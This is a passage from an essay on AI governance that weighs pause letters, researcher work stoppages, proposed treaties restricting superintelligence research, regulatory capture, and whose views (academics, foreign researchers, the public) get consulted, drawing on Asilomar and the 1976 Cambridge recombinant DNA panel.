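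OpenAI supported both letters, and it can consistently want open models now and the option of a slowdown later. The two aims would conflict if governments tried to enforce the slowdown, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Any serious plan to control the pace would therefore have to cover the release of weights, and the developers who release them would have the most reason to resist.

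Some researchers reject such appeals. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the reaction to the open letters of 2023, which called for a pause in AI development or compared its risks to those of pandemics and nuclear war. Critics accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors, or of neglecting the harm that AI was already doing to people and the environment. Others pointed out that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused their own work. The last criticism applies less to the 2026 statement, because most of its signatories were employees who had no power to pause anything.

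Employees could put pressure on their companies without waiting for a government. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a coordinated work stoppage, starting with a survey of whether employees would sign any version of a pledge that binds them only once enough others have joined. Signing a statement carries little risk, but someone who pledges to stop work could lose their job, so the number of people willing to pledge would be much better evidence of how researchers might behave under a ban.

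### Treaties that would forbid some AI research

Other proposals would go much further than preparation. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only once most scientists agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the call by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it.

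Requiring a scientific consensus before a ban ends would give scientists an unusual role in deciding when to end it. The length of the ban would then depend heavily on who counted as a scientist. If the consensus had to include AI safety researchers, a few hundred people could keep the ban in force indefinitely. If it meant a majority of everyone who publishes on machine learning, the ban might end much sooner. This difficulty did not arise at Asilomar because the scientists who had asked for the pause also met to end it.

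MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model. It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because a better method would let people build dangerous systems with less computing power. The limit on computing power would mainly affect companies that can afford huge data centres, but the research restrictions would reach academics and students, who may need only an idea and a modest computer, and who could publish the result in a few pages. Those restrictions would be closer to the encryption controls than to a ban on building large models, and would probably meet more of the resistance that the encryption controls did.

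States might agree to a moratorium even if many researchers opposed it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to one, though it accepts that growing concern among researchers and the public does not necessarily change policy. A treaty made for national security could skip consultation. Governments would then have to enforce it on researchers who had no part in writing it and might not share their fears.

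### Capture and the people nobody asks

The usual objection to consulting an industry about its own regulation is capture, in which the regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. A large AI company could support strict licensing because it can afford lawyers that a start-up cannot. It could also use its technical knowledge to persuade officials that only the rules it already follows are workable. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, and a sceptic might reasonably ask why companies would welcome a limit that hurt them.

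Large companies employ lobbyists and can get a meeting with a minister even if there is no formal consultation. Academics and small developers who can't get such meetings depend on an open consultation to be heard. Officials also need technical advice to write a rule that works. When the US government paused funding for dangerous virus research in 2014, it stopped some surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation, a mistake that flu researchers could have pointed out beforehand.

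An agency can consult researchers without letting them decide. It can publish every submission, require contributors to disclose who pays them, seek out critics, and explain in writing why it accepted or rejected their main arguments. These measures make capture easier to detect but don't prevent it, since officials may still hope for a well-paid job in the industry. They also address the danger that Folger's experiments revealed, because researchers who lose an argument can at least see that someone considered it.

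Researchers don't always share their employers' views. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that leading researchers have publicly criticised their companies' decisions and pushed for more government oversight. Companies compete so fiercely for these researchers that some of them can risk disagreeing with their managers. Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* while at Anthropic and resigned less than two months later. An agency could learn more from such researchers by interviewing them without their employers present.

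Officials can also capture the researchers they consult. The cryptographers in the 1980 study group at first did not want to be bound by national security restrictions, but they came to accept the need for them as a working hypothesis, without having seen the secret evidence. Davida may have been right to worry that the government would use their agreement to justify further controls. Researchers who join such a group lend it their reputation, and officials may then treat the matter as settled even if other researchers disagree.

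Governments that hear only from the largest laboratories will miss most of the field. A survey reported by Tech Brew (2025) found that people in the AI industry were more willing than the British public to let companies train models on any publicly available data (25 percent versus 20 percent), whereas academics sided with the public. The survey team complained that the range of views among researchers was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Field and colleagues recommend that policy discussions include both companies and academics because the two groups see automated AI research so differently.

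Foreign researchers are even easier to overlook. Almost all the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worked for American companies, though SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) notes that staff at Inherent, a London laboratory, also signed. The statement called for an international effort, which would need China's cooperation. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people there doubted AI would soon improve itself explosively, and that Chinese companies mostly wanted to make money from applications. Researchers who think the danger is remote will see little reason to give up their work to prevent it, and a treaty drafted in the United States is unlikely to persuade them.

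The public also has a claim to be heard, since it would bear much of the risk. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Common Dreams reports that in a Data for Progress poll of just over 1,300 likely voters, 68 percent supported the Sanders-Casar bill and 25 percent opposed it. Public support gives a ban democratic authority, but it won't necessarily make researchers obey. They may resent a rule more if they think voters misunderstood the subject.

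The scientists at Asilomar had left the public out almost entirely. In 1976, when Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of them molecular biologists, to study the risks. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work proceed with some precautions beyond those the NIH required, and the council wrote this advice into law in early 1977.
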